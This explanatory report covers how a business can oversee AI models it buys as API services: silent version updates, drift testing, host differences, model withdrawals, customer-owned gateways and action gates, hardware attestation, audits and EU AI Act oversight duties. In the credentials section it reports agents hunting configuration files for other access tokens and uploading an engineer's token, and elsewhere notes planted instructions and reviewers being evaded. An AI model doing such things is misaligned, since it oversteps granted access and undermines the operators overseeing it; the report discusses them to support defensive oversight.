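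Customers usually choose a model version by name. A snapshot is a name for one fixed version, while an alias is a name whose underlying version the provider can change. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. If the shop had tested its refund prompts only in the first month, its results would have described a model that had long been out of use. DeepSeek listed the releases in public notes, but a customer who relied on the name alone would have missed them.

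*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on what they publish about changes after release. The scorecard has 29 questions and a maximum of 37 points. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned model names in its API | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
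| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested in its safety report | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets an outsider link a response to the safety evaluation of that version | 0 |

Most of these providers test their models and publish the results, but customers have no way to connect the results to the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which dated version received the scores. Anthropic comes closest to providing this connection. It reports that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal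 versions.

Pinning a snapshot is still worthwhile because it rules out the changes that an alias allows, but it may not keep the whole system fixed. The provider sets the model name in an API response, and a customer can't verify the weights, instructions and filters behind it. Lowering the randomness of the output makes answers from one version more alike but doesn't keep that version in service.

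Changelogs record launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that only three or four providers (their paper gives both numbers) document behaviour changes in existing versions, and that two flag the changes that matter for safety.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two raters would agree. A gap of one or two points between providers therefore means little. The zero in the last row is firmer, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often models change, so a provider with a low score might have changed nothing. Likewise, a score of 44.4% doesn't mean that providers hide 55.6% of their updates.

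### The same model from different hosts

Several companies may serve a model under the same name, but their services can differ. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A customer who switches hosts to keep an old version may gain some time, but may also get different filters.

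Hosts of open-weight models can also store the weights at different levels of precision. Using fewer bits per weight saves memory but can change the output. Of seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later check whether a version is identical to the one it tested. Both practices show that hosts could disclose more.

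In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models using data from October to December 2025. Of the 29 providers in their sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices mostly stayed close to the developer's own, but speed, maximum prompt length, supported features and error messages varied more. By choosing among hosts, customers could have paid 37.8% less for Qwen3-32B than by buying directly from its developer, and could have raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%.

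The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. They didn't compare the quality of the hosts' answers, so the savings hold only if a cheaper or faster host does the job equally well.

Li and colleagues describe hosts that return the wrong status code or an empty error message. If the shop runs its judge model on such a host, and its gate treats an empty reply as "no objection", the gate lets outputs through unchecked whenever the host has a problem. A shorter maximum prompt could also cause trouble, for instance if the shop's software cuts the order record to fit.

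Researchers noticed such changes well before the current models were released. Abraham and Bucknall cite work from 2021 on shifts in commercial machine-learning APIs and several later studies of drift in deployed language models. In some of the more recent work, researchers test whether two sets of outputs could plausibly come from the same model, which a customer can also do without access to the weights.

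### How a customer can detect a change

The shop can run a simple version of such a test. It sends a fixed type of request to the service at regular intervals and counts how often the result is wrong, badly formatted or a refusal. Suppose the model refuses 8 of 200 test prompts in March and 18 of another 200 in April. The refusal rate has risen from 4% to 9%, but some of that could be chance. A standard test divides the difference by the variation that chance alone would produce:

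z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts, and p the rate over all 400 prompts, which is 26/400 or 6.5%. This gives

z = 0.05 / √(0.065 × 0.935 × 0.01) ≈ 2.0

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). That is just below the usual 5% limit, so the shop would count it as a change. But the formula is approximate, and a version that corrects for whole-number counts gives about 7%. The shop has good reason to investigate, but not to announce that the provider has altered the model.

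If the shop runs the test every week at the 5% level, it should expect

52 × 0.05 = 2.6

false alarms a year, even if the provider changes nothing.

A stricter limit reduces false alarms but also makes the test miss real changes. At the 0.1% level, the shop would have one false alarm in about 19 years, but April's refusals would have to reach 27 instead of 18 to trigger an alarm. It is better to repeat the test after an alarm and act only if the repeat also shows a change. If the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, or about once every eight years. The repeat requires a second set of 200 results from the original period, which the shop has to collect at the start because the old version may no longer be available after an alarm.

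The test can also miss a change. If the true refusal rate had risen from 4% to 9%, comparing 200 prompts with another 200 would detect it only about half the time. The shop would need about 380 prompts in each round to detect it 80% of the time. Rare errors require many more test cases. To detect a rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 2% with the same reliability, the shop would need about 2,300 in each round.

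Using the same 200 prompts every time makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the model again refuses all 8 prompts it refused in March, plus 10 others. If nothing had changed, each prompt that switched would be equally likely to have done so in either direction, and the chance of all ten switching the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The same totals that were inconclusive with different prompts are therefore strong evidence of a change when the prompts are the same. The shop should still add new prompts from time to time, since a fixed set becomes less representative as the shop's products and customers change.

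If the shop tests refusals with dangerous requests, the provider's abuse monitoring may not be able to distinguish the tests from an attack, and repeated tests could lead to a warning or even a suspension. Past complaints are safer test cases, and they also show the kind of refusal that costs the shop money. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have clauses in their terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could extend to it, so the shop should read its provider's terms before it publishes a comparison.

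A significant result doesn't identify the cause. Before blaming the provider, the shop has to check that its own prompt, tools and gateway haven't changed. If most of the new refusals have a refusal code, the provider probably changed a filter. If the model wrote them as ordinary replies, the cause is more likely to be in the model or its instructions. If the serving model's name has changed, rerouting may explain the new refusals. The shop can make these comparisons only if it has kept the full responses from both rounds, including the codes.

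### When the service ends

Even a pinned snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the shutdown covers their dated snapshots and the versions customers had fine-tuned. Requests to these names will then return an error instead of going to a newer model. An error is inconvenient but safer for oversight than an automatic switch, because nobody can overlook it. GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, while its recommended replacement costs $1 and $5. A deployer that uses GPT-5 mini as a judge at its action gate may therefore be tempted to check less.

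Six months is enough time to test a replacement, but customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such notice. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, as quoted by Willison (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

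The order followed the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic argued that their technique hadn't exposed any capability unique to the new models, and that less capable ones could find the same software vulnerabilities. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the model's return the next day. At first, Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there too.

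A shop that had moved its refund agent to Fable 5 in those first three days would have lost access to the model for almost three weeks. It could have switched to an older Claude model the same evening, but without its usual precautions. In the earlier example of a staged release, the shop needed six days of refunds to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 1%. After a sudden suspension, it would have to use an untested combination of model and prompt for all its customers, or have employees handle the complaints until the tests were done. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had the stricter classifier, so test results from June no longer fully applied.

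A provider may also choose to end a contract. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but wouldn't supply any future models in the meantime. The developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor were not parties to the dispute.

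The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

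The law may offer little help in such a dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. For most of the autumn, developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had to plan for a shutdown on 12 November, which OpenAI then called off. Any who had already moved to another model had needed to test it and adjust their checkpoints.

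## How can a customer keep control without holding the model?

A customer can't prevent a provider from changing or withdrawing a model, but it can limit the damage when the model makes a mistake or is withdrawn. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviews 120 studies of models sold as services, 50 of which propose a protective measure. Customers can add 20 of these measures to an unmodified API without the provider's help. The other 30 require changes to the model or its servers. They include every measure that uses cryptography or special hardware to protect customers from the provider.

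The shop can therefore build much of its oversight alone but has to ask the provider for the rest. Researchers tried only 15 of the 50 measures on a live commercial service. None of the 120 studies tested how measures at different layers work together, so the evidence for the design that follows applies only to its individual parts.

### A gateway the customer owns

The design starts with a gateway that the shop controls and that alone has the key to the provider's API. Scripts and agents can reach the model only through this gateway, so the shop can see and hold every message and can cut off the model with one switch.

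A company can run its own gateway without hosting the model. An older version of GitLab's software-development product by default sent customers' requests through a gateway that GitLab hosted. Customers could instead install the gateway on their own machines, keep the logs there and connect it to their own model or to one on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. If another company runs the gateway, that company can also read or redirect requests. Zhou, Luo and colleagues add that the customer of such an intermediary can't normally verify which model answers.

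The gateway can also replace names and addresses with placeholders and restore them in the reply. This masking is the only method in the survey that lets customers hide data from a provider without the provider's help. It protects explicit identifiers better than meaning, because a complaint that a pregnancy test arrived late is revealing even without a name. Heavier masking makes the answers less useful. If the gateway also hides the product, the model can't determine whether the returns policy covers it.

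Each check in a gateway typically adds 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay, and the gateway itself can fail. If the gateway and the provider are each down 0.1% of the time, and never at the same time, support is unavailable for about 86 minutes a month instead of 43.

### Tools and credentials on the customer's side

If the shop's own code runs the refund tool, the shop can stop a payment even though it can't stop the model, but it then has to provide a safe place for tools to run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that only OpenAI offers a full isolated workspace as a ready-made product. The others mostly give customers guidance on building their own.

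An agent can misuse any credential within its reach. In one case Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent ran into a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

The shop should therefore keep its payment key outside the agent's workspace. The agent proposes a refund, and the gate uses the key only after approving the refund. The key should expire after an hour and work only for refunds to the original card, up to the amount paid. Then a bug in the gate can't cause a larger refund, and the shop can revoke the key without waiting for the provider.

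Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolated workspaces as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the shop starts offering store credit, its agent can't issue any until an employee creates the permission.

Some designs go further and separate planning from reading. One model writes a plan based only on the user's request, and another reads outside documents but can't choose tools. According to Zhou, Luo and colleagues, developers can build this on top of a commercial API, and it prevents text in a document from changing which tools run. But the agent also can't respond to unexpected information that is legitimate. If the courier's page shows that a parcel is stuck at customs and needs a form, the agent can't fetch the form unless the plan allowed for it.

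### Held outputs and a reviewer from another supplier

Without access to the serving software, the shop can't use a probe to interrupt the model. It can get part of that protection by holding the whole response, including any tool calls, until its checks are complete. The shopper waits as long as they would with any filter on finished replies, and the shop still can't hold calls to the provider's server tools.

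The shop can use a second model to review questions that a fixed rule can't settle. Buying this model from another supplier makes sense because a silent update to the agent's model then leaves the reviewer unchanged. The two models may also make different mistakes, but both probably learned from much of the same public text, so the shop should check on its own cases how often both make the same mistake.

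The reviewer can partly make up for the missing reasoning text. The shop can require its agent to name the order line and the policy clause behind each refund, and the reviewer can compare these with the records. This check can expose a false justification, though it doesn't reveal how the agent arrived at the amount.

The cost in money is small. Suppose the reviewer charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, like the replacement for GPT-5 mini. If it reads 3,000 tokens per refund and writes 1,100, most of them hidden reasoning, 1,000 refunds cost

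1,000 × (3,000 × $1 + 1,100 × $5) / 1,000,000 = $8.50

a day. The delay of a few seconds, the false alarms and the fact that a second company receives the complaints are more serious. Reviewers of this kind are also fallible against determined opponents: Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite tests in which researchers got past most of the model-based checks they tried. Any limit that must always hold belongs in ordinary code.

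### Logs, versions and a substitute

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's message to the final answer, and lists what to record for each kind of threat. The list includes prompts, tool outputs, the source and a content fingerprint of every retrieved document, and where in the prompt the application inserted outside text. As a position paper, it doesn't measure how much such logs help. But the shop's own software handles most of the eight stages and can record them without the provider's cooperation.

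With a full record, the shop could confirm that the figure in the order data was 40 when the agent wrote 400, which rules out a clerk's typing error. A record of the chat alone wouldn't show this. The shop could also test a new check on last year's conversations before using it on live ones. At 50 kilobytes per case, a year of refunds takes up about 18 gigabytes, so storage is cheap. The bigger burden is having another copy of customers' personal data to protect and to delete on time.

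Pinning a snapshot gives the customer some of the stability of frozen weights, as long as the provider keeps that version running and the customer repeats its tests for drift. The customer also misses improvements in newer versions.

A tested substitute model gives the customer a known fallback again. The shop could permanently send 5% of refunds to the substitute, through the same gate. As in the earlier staged-release example, six days of results would be enough to check that its error rate is below 1%. The shop could also compare the two models. If refusals rise for both, the complaints have probably changed, but if they rise for only one, the cause is more likely that model or its provider.

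Maintaining two models takes more staff time, partly because providers build similar safeguards differently. According to Ansari, AWS sells output filtering as a configurable layer, OpenAI offers it as a separate free service, Google controls it through thresholds for four categories of harm, and Anthropic enforces it on its own servers. A customer that relies on one provider's filter has to rebuild it when switching providers, but can keep a filter that runs in its own gateway.

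### Between an ordinary API and self-hosting

A customer that wants more control can pay for a dedicated deployment, where the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Zhou, Luo and colleagues say such deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government. A dedicated deployment also keeps other customers off the same machines. On shared servers, response times can reveal something about other people's prompts if the provider reuses stored computations between customers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which seven of 17 API providers did this. Reserved capacity is a different product that guarantees speed but gives the customer no extra control over the model.

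A customer can also run an open-weight model on someone else's servers. This makes it easier to leave the host, and the customer can compare the host's answers with those of the original weights. In a mid-2024 audit cited by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, researchers tested 31 services running Llama models at nine companies, and 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's released weights. The test used about ten samples per prompt and had a median power of 77%, so it would catch a typical distortion about three times in four. With a closed model, a customer can compare the service's answers only with its earlier ones.

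A customer who buys a closed model through a cloud platform is subject to the platform's rules as well as the developer's. Ansari gives the example of Google, which runs its own check for child abuse material on images sent to Anthropic's models through Google's platform, and keeps logs of prompts and responses from certain advanced models for 60 days. A customer would not learn about either practice from Anthropic's terms alone.

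### What hardware attestation proves

Customers can't use any of these arrangements to find out which program produced a particular answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists substitutions that an API can hide, such as a smaller model at busy times, a lower reasoning budget or a stored answer to a similar question. Each saves the provider money, and customers can't detect rare substitutions from the text. The list isn't evidence that providers make these substitutions.

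Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software an external service is running. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key built into the chip. An attestation service verifies the signature. The customer's software then compares the fingerprint with the published one for the approved version, and sends its prompt only if they match.

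Cohere, an AI developer that sells such a service, explains in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that the graphics processor needs the same protection because prompts, weights and activations pass through its memory. The main processor needs protection too because, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out, it handles the readable text before the graphics processor starts work.

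Zhou, Luo and colleagues reported that the protected mode on one generation of NVIDIA chips slowed most requests by less than 7%, so a five-second reply would take at most about 5.4 seconds. Proving mathematically which model ran is slower by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk.

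Attestation could link a response to a tested version of the model, a link that providers don't currently offer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed statement that a particular model, given particular inputs and a stated system prompt, produced a particular output. Microsoft already publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt for one of its confidential services, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

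But an attested answer can still be wrong. If the approved version writes 400 instead of 40, attestation confirms only that the approved version made the mistake. Attestation also helps little unless someone independent has examined the approved program, because a fingerprint identifies software without describing what it does. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several other problems, including a malicious software image from the model's supplier, an application that logs the text it processes, and physical attacks. Cohere's *Security Model* adds that the operator can still see when requests arrive and how large they are, and can stop the machine.

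Signed statements that don't involve hardware prove less. *AEX* (2026) proposes signatures that link a request to its response, which can reveal tampering in transit. The paper states that these signatures don't prove that the service used particular weights or had no hidden prompts. A dishonest signer can also sign a false statement.

The technique can also protect a supplier from its customer. In NVIDIA's design, a closed model runs on machines that someone else operates, but the operator's administrators can't read the weights or the working memory. If the shop were the operator, it would know where the model ran and could switch it off, but it couldn't run a probe. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced a research paper written with the security company Pattern Labs, lists two aims, protecting model weights and protecting users' data. Neither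 aim requires proving to customers which version answered, though the same hardware could do that.

### How ready are these mechanisms?

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, mainly with regulators in mind. Fifteen count as currently deployable, two as near-term (two to three years), two as needing research (five to ten years) and one as speculative. These are the ones most relevant to the shop:

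| Mechanism | Rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and gates for agents' actions | Deployable | All four companies offer some form |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning blocks | Deployable | Two companies offer them, but outsiders can't verify the signatures |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | The reports rely on the honesty of whoever writes them |
| Attestation of a protected machine | Near-term | The hardware is available, but not through the four companies' model APIs |
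| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research | Academic designs |
| Mathematical proof of which model ran | Requires research | Demonstrations on small models |

"Deployable" here means only that a major provider sells the technical basis for a mechanism. The mechanism may still not give reliable assurance. The ratings assume that the company running the service cooperates. Ansari also judged how well the mechanisms would hold up if that company were the adversary, and found them adequate in only 11 of 60 judgments. Most of those 11 involve an adversary with few resources. None of the twenty mechanisms was rated adequate against a state-level adversary.

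The ratings are largely one person's judgments, based on documents mostly as they stood in May 2026. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on two. Ansari also leaves Azure out of the comparison. Microsoft has a confidential service, so the omission may make attestation look further from deployment than it is. The rating for exposed reasoning text may be too generous, because Ansari counts it as deployable partly on the grounds that Anthropic returns it in full, which Anthropic's current documentation contradicts.

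### What a contract and an audit can add

Where the technology can't yet provide proof, a customer can ask for promises. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. They also define the promise a customer would want. For every request x, the service should satisfy

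D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ)

Here S(x) is the distribution of outputs from the system that runs, and M*(x) is the distribution from the model in the contract. D measures the difference between them, and ε allows for harmless rounding differences. The second condition requires the charge c to equal the published price π for the τ tokens actually used. A contract could make the first condition testable, for example by setting a maximum rise in refusals on 400 agreed prompts.

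The shop would also want notice before the provider changes the weights, filters, standing instructions or routing. The provider could make urgent safety fixes without notice but would have to disclose them afterwards. A right to logs should cover what the shop can't record itself: server-tool calls, the exact version behind each response and the reason for each refusal. An incident clause should require the provider to report stopped agents and data leaks within a fixed time, with enough detail for the shop to find half-finished refunds. Ansari cites a proposal to separate AI incident reports from liability, as aviation does, and providers may report more if each report doesn't risk a lawsuit.

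These terms add little delay, but a small shop probably can't negotiate them and has to compare the standard ones on offer. A contract also can't prevent a bad refund or override a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. It is mostly useful alongside the shop's own tests, which can show that something has changed but not what changed.

An independent auditor can examine things that no customer can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of leading AI companies in which auditors would have secure access to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches current best practice. They recommend AAL-2, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant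 deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Each finding should therefore come with the conditions under which it holds, and expire when those conditions no longer apply. Automatic monitoring should check for changes in the API's behaviour. Such audits concern large risks like misuse and theft of data, so even a good one won't show whether a model reads the shop's order records correctly.

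### The refund agent under three arrangements

The table compares a self-hosted model, an API with tools on the shop's side, and an agent that the provider runs.

| Checkpoint | Self-hosted model | Ordinary API | Provider-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the shopper's message | Yes | Yes | Only if the message passes through the shop first |
| Screening documents and tool results | Yes | Yes, except for the provider's server tools | Only for material the shop supplies |
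| Probes and steering | Yes | Provider only | Provider only |
| Stopping an answer | After any token | The shop can withhold the text or close the connection | If the product allows it |
| Filtering the finished reply | Yes | Yes | Only if the reply returns through the shop |
| Action gate | Yes | Yes | If the product offers approval; the payment company can also set limits |
| Delaying a refund | Yes | Yes | If the payment account can queue refunds |
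| Reviewing logs | Everything, including recomputed activations | Visible text, tool calls and payments | What the provider exports, plus payments |
| Rolling back | To any saved version | While the provider keeps the version | If the provider offers an older version |
| Shutting off | Yes | Yes | The shop can revoke the payment key, but other work may continue |

Moving from self-hosting to an ordinary API removes the probes and weakens logs and rollback, but leaves the action gate intact. Moving to a provider-run agent affects far more controls. The shop's most dependable control is then the payment company's limit on the payment key, which blocks the 400 euros even if the shop never receives the proposed call.

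### Is an action gate enough?

People who study agents disagree about how much it matters that a customer lacks access to the model. One view is that agents cause harm through their actions, so a customer who can check every action has what it needs. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, misjudges what an action will affect, follows instructions planted in a document, or pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases. If an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address, auto mode's classifier can block the transfer without access to the agent's reasoning text or information about what prompted the attempt.

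Likewise, the shop's rule stops the 400 euros regardless of why the agent chose that amount, and it still works after an unannounced model update. Ansari makes the related point that retraining can remove safeguards inside a model but leaves a separate gate or filter in place.

The opposing view is that a gate catches only what looks wrong from outside, and that diagnosis, early warning and defence against manipulated inputs require access to the model's internals. Auto mode also offers some support for this view. Its program for scanning tool results for planted instructions is a probe on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic added it because an agent influenced by planted instructions might choose actions that the classifier accepts. Anthropic also calls blocking actions and monitoring reasoning "complementary", since reasoning can reveal a problem when the actions look harmless, and a model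 that hides its reasoning can still attempt a forbidden action.

Auto mode shows that a gate can work without reasoning text, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Its classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, so it doesn't show that a gate is sufficient. The probe is good evidence for screening inputs but weaker evidence for internal access, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the probe uses activations or only text, and a customer that runs its own tools can screen their results in its own gateway.

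A gate can also give early warning of a rise in the errors it recognises. Suppose a shop's gate normally blocks ten refunds a day, then blocks twenty a day for a week. The week's total is 140 instead of 70, and chance alone would usually change it by less than about 17. The shop would know that something had changed, but it would have to vary the prompt and rerun cases to find the cause. A provider could look at the reasoning text, which might be quicker.

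The disagreement is mostly about whether someone can recognise a harmful action from the proposed call and the customer's records. It is easy to check the size of a refund this way. It is harder to judge whether a coding agent should delete files whose ownership is unclear, though better records would help with that more than access to the model's activations would.

A customer may be unable to keep control when the harm is a refusal. If a shop's agent denies a refund because of the shopper's surname, it never calls the refund tool, so a gate on that tool has nothing to check. An employee who reviewed the refusal would read a plausible reason, so the shop would have to resend cases with different surnames to see whether the decision changes. Someone with access to the model's internals might find the cause, but a provider has little reason to investigate one shop's refusals unless a contract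 or an audit requires it.

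## Who must provide human oversight under the law?

A small customer can rarely negotiate the terms when it buys a model, but some laws assign oversight duties directly. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), these systems include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III). The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants usually is.

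### Two meanings of "provider"

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name (quoted in *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act). A service provider that only runs the model may have a different role.

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool from a software company, and the tool calls a model that a third company runs. The software company is the tool's legal provider, meaning its provider under the Act. The employer is the deployer, and the third company is the service provider. If the employer builds the tool itself, it is both legal provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

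### What legal providers and deployers must do

Article 14 covers the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the legal provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
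- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The legal provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the legal provider or distributor and the authorities.

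Together, the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs to intervene, but neither mentions time. A recruiter with four seconds per applicant arguably lacks the "necessary support", though the Act sets no minimum review time.

Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. For certain biometric identification systems, however, at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border control. For other systems, it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

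### Dates, guidelines and standards

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

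One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, official technical specifications that translate the Act's requirements into practice. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Omnibus, says in its preamble that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard on oversight, a company has to work out for itself what allows people to "effectively" oversee a system.

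The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still imposes the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained.

The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that guidance on the duties will follow. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has its own guidance on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

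The draft guidelines close two possible loopholes. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains. A company also can't avoid the category by splitting a hiring tool into several agents, because linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system under the guidelines. The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, but authorities are expected to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026).

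### A hiring tool on an external model

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and builds a tool that sends each CV to an external model for a score. A recruiter reads the 200 with the highest scores, and the employer's software rejects the other 1,800. The recruiter can overrule the model about anyone on the shortlist, but not about a good applicant who was left off it. Most of the harm this tool could do would come from the 1,800 rejections that nobody reviews.

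The employer can fix this without the supplier's help. It can hold the rejection emails for a week and have the recruiter read a random 100 of the rejected CVs. If 36 of the 1,800 rejections (2%) are wrong, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. At three minutes per CV, this takes five hours, compared with 90 hours for all 1,800. The sample can reveal a recurring fault but would miss most of the 36, so the recruiter would have to search the remaining CVs for similar cases.

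Other duties depend partly on the supplier:

| What the employer must be able to do | What it can do alone | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | Test it on past applications | Known weaknesses of the model |
| Interpret a score | Have the tool cite lines of the CV and the job criteria | The model's reasoning, if it needs more than a justification |
| Override or reverse a result | Hold rejections and reopen applications | Nothing, if its own code sends the emails |
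| Stop the tool | Block calls at its gateway | A stop function, if the service provider runs the agent |
| Monitor the tool | Repeat tests and compare results for different groups | Notice of changes to the model or its filters |
| Keep logs | Save CVs, prompts, scores and decisions | Server logs and the exact model version |
| Inform applicants | Tell them that the tool is in use | Nothing |

The employer must also inform its staff and their representatives if, for example, it uses the tool to rank staff for promotion.

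The logging duty in Article 26 covers fewer records as the deployer gives up control. An employer whose own code calls the model can keep nearly everything in the table, while one that uses an agent run entirely by the service provider may have only a list of scores. An auditor would have more need of the missing records in the second case. An employer that builds the tool can benefit less from this narrower duty, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

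### What the supplier owes the employer

The Act gives the employer some help in getting the rest. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the model. Makers must include test results in the documentation they give the authorities on request, but the article doesn't expressly require them to give those results to customers. It also protects trade secrets, so the employer can't count on getting the model's full reasoning text.

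The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the legal provider needs to comply. Article 25 doesn't mention silent updates, so the employer would want the agreement to cover them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which could help employers too small to negotiate their own.

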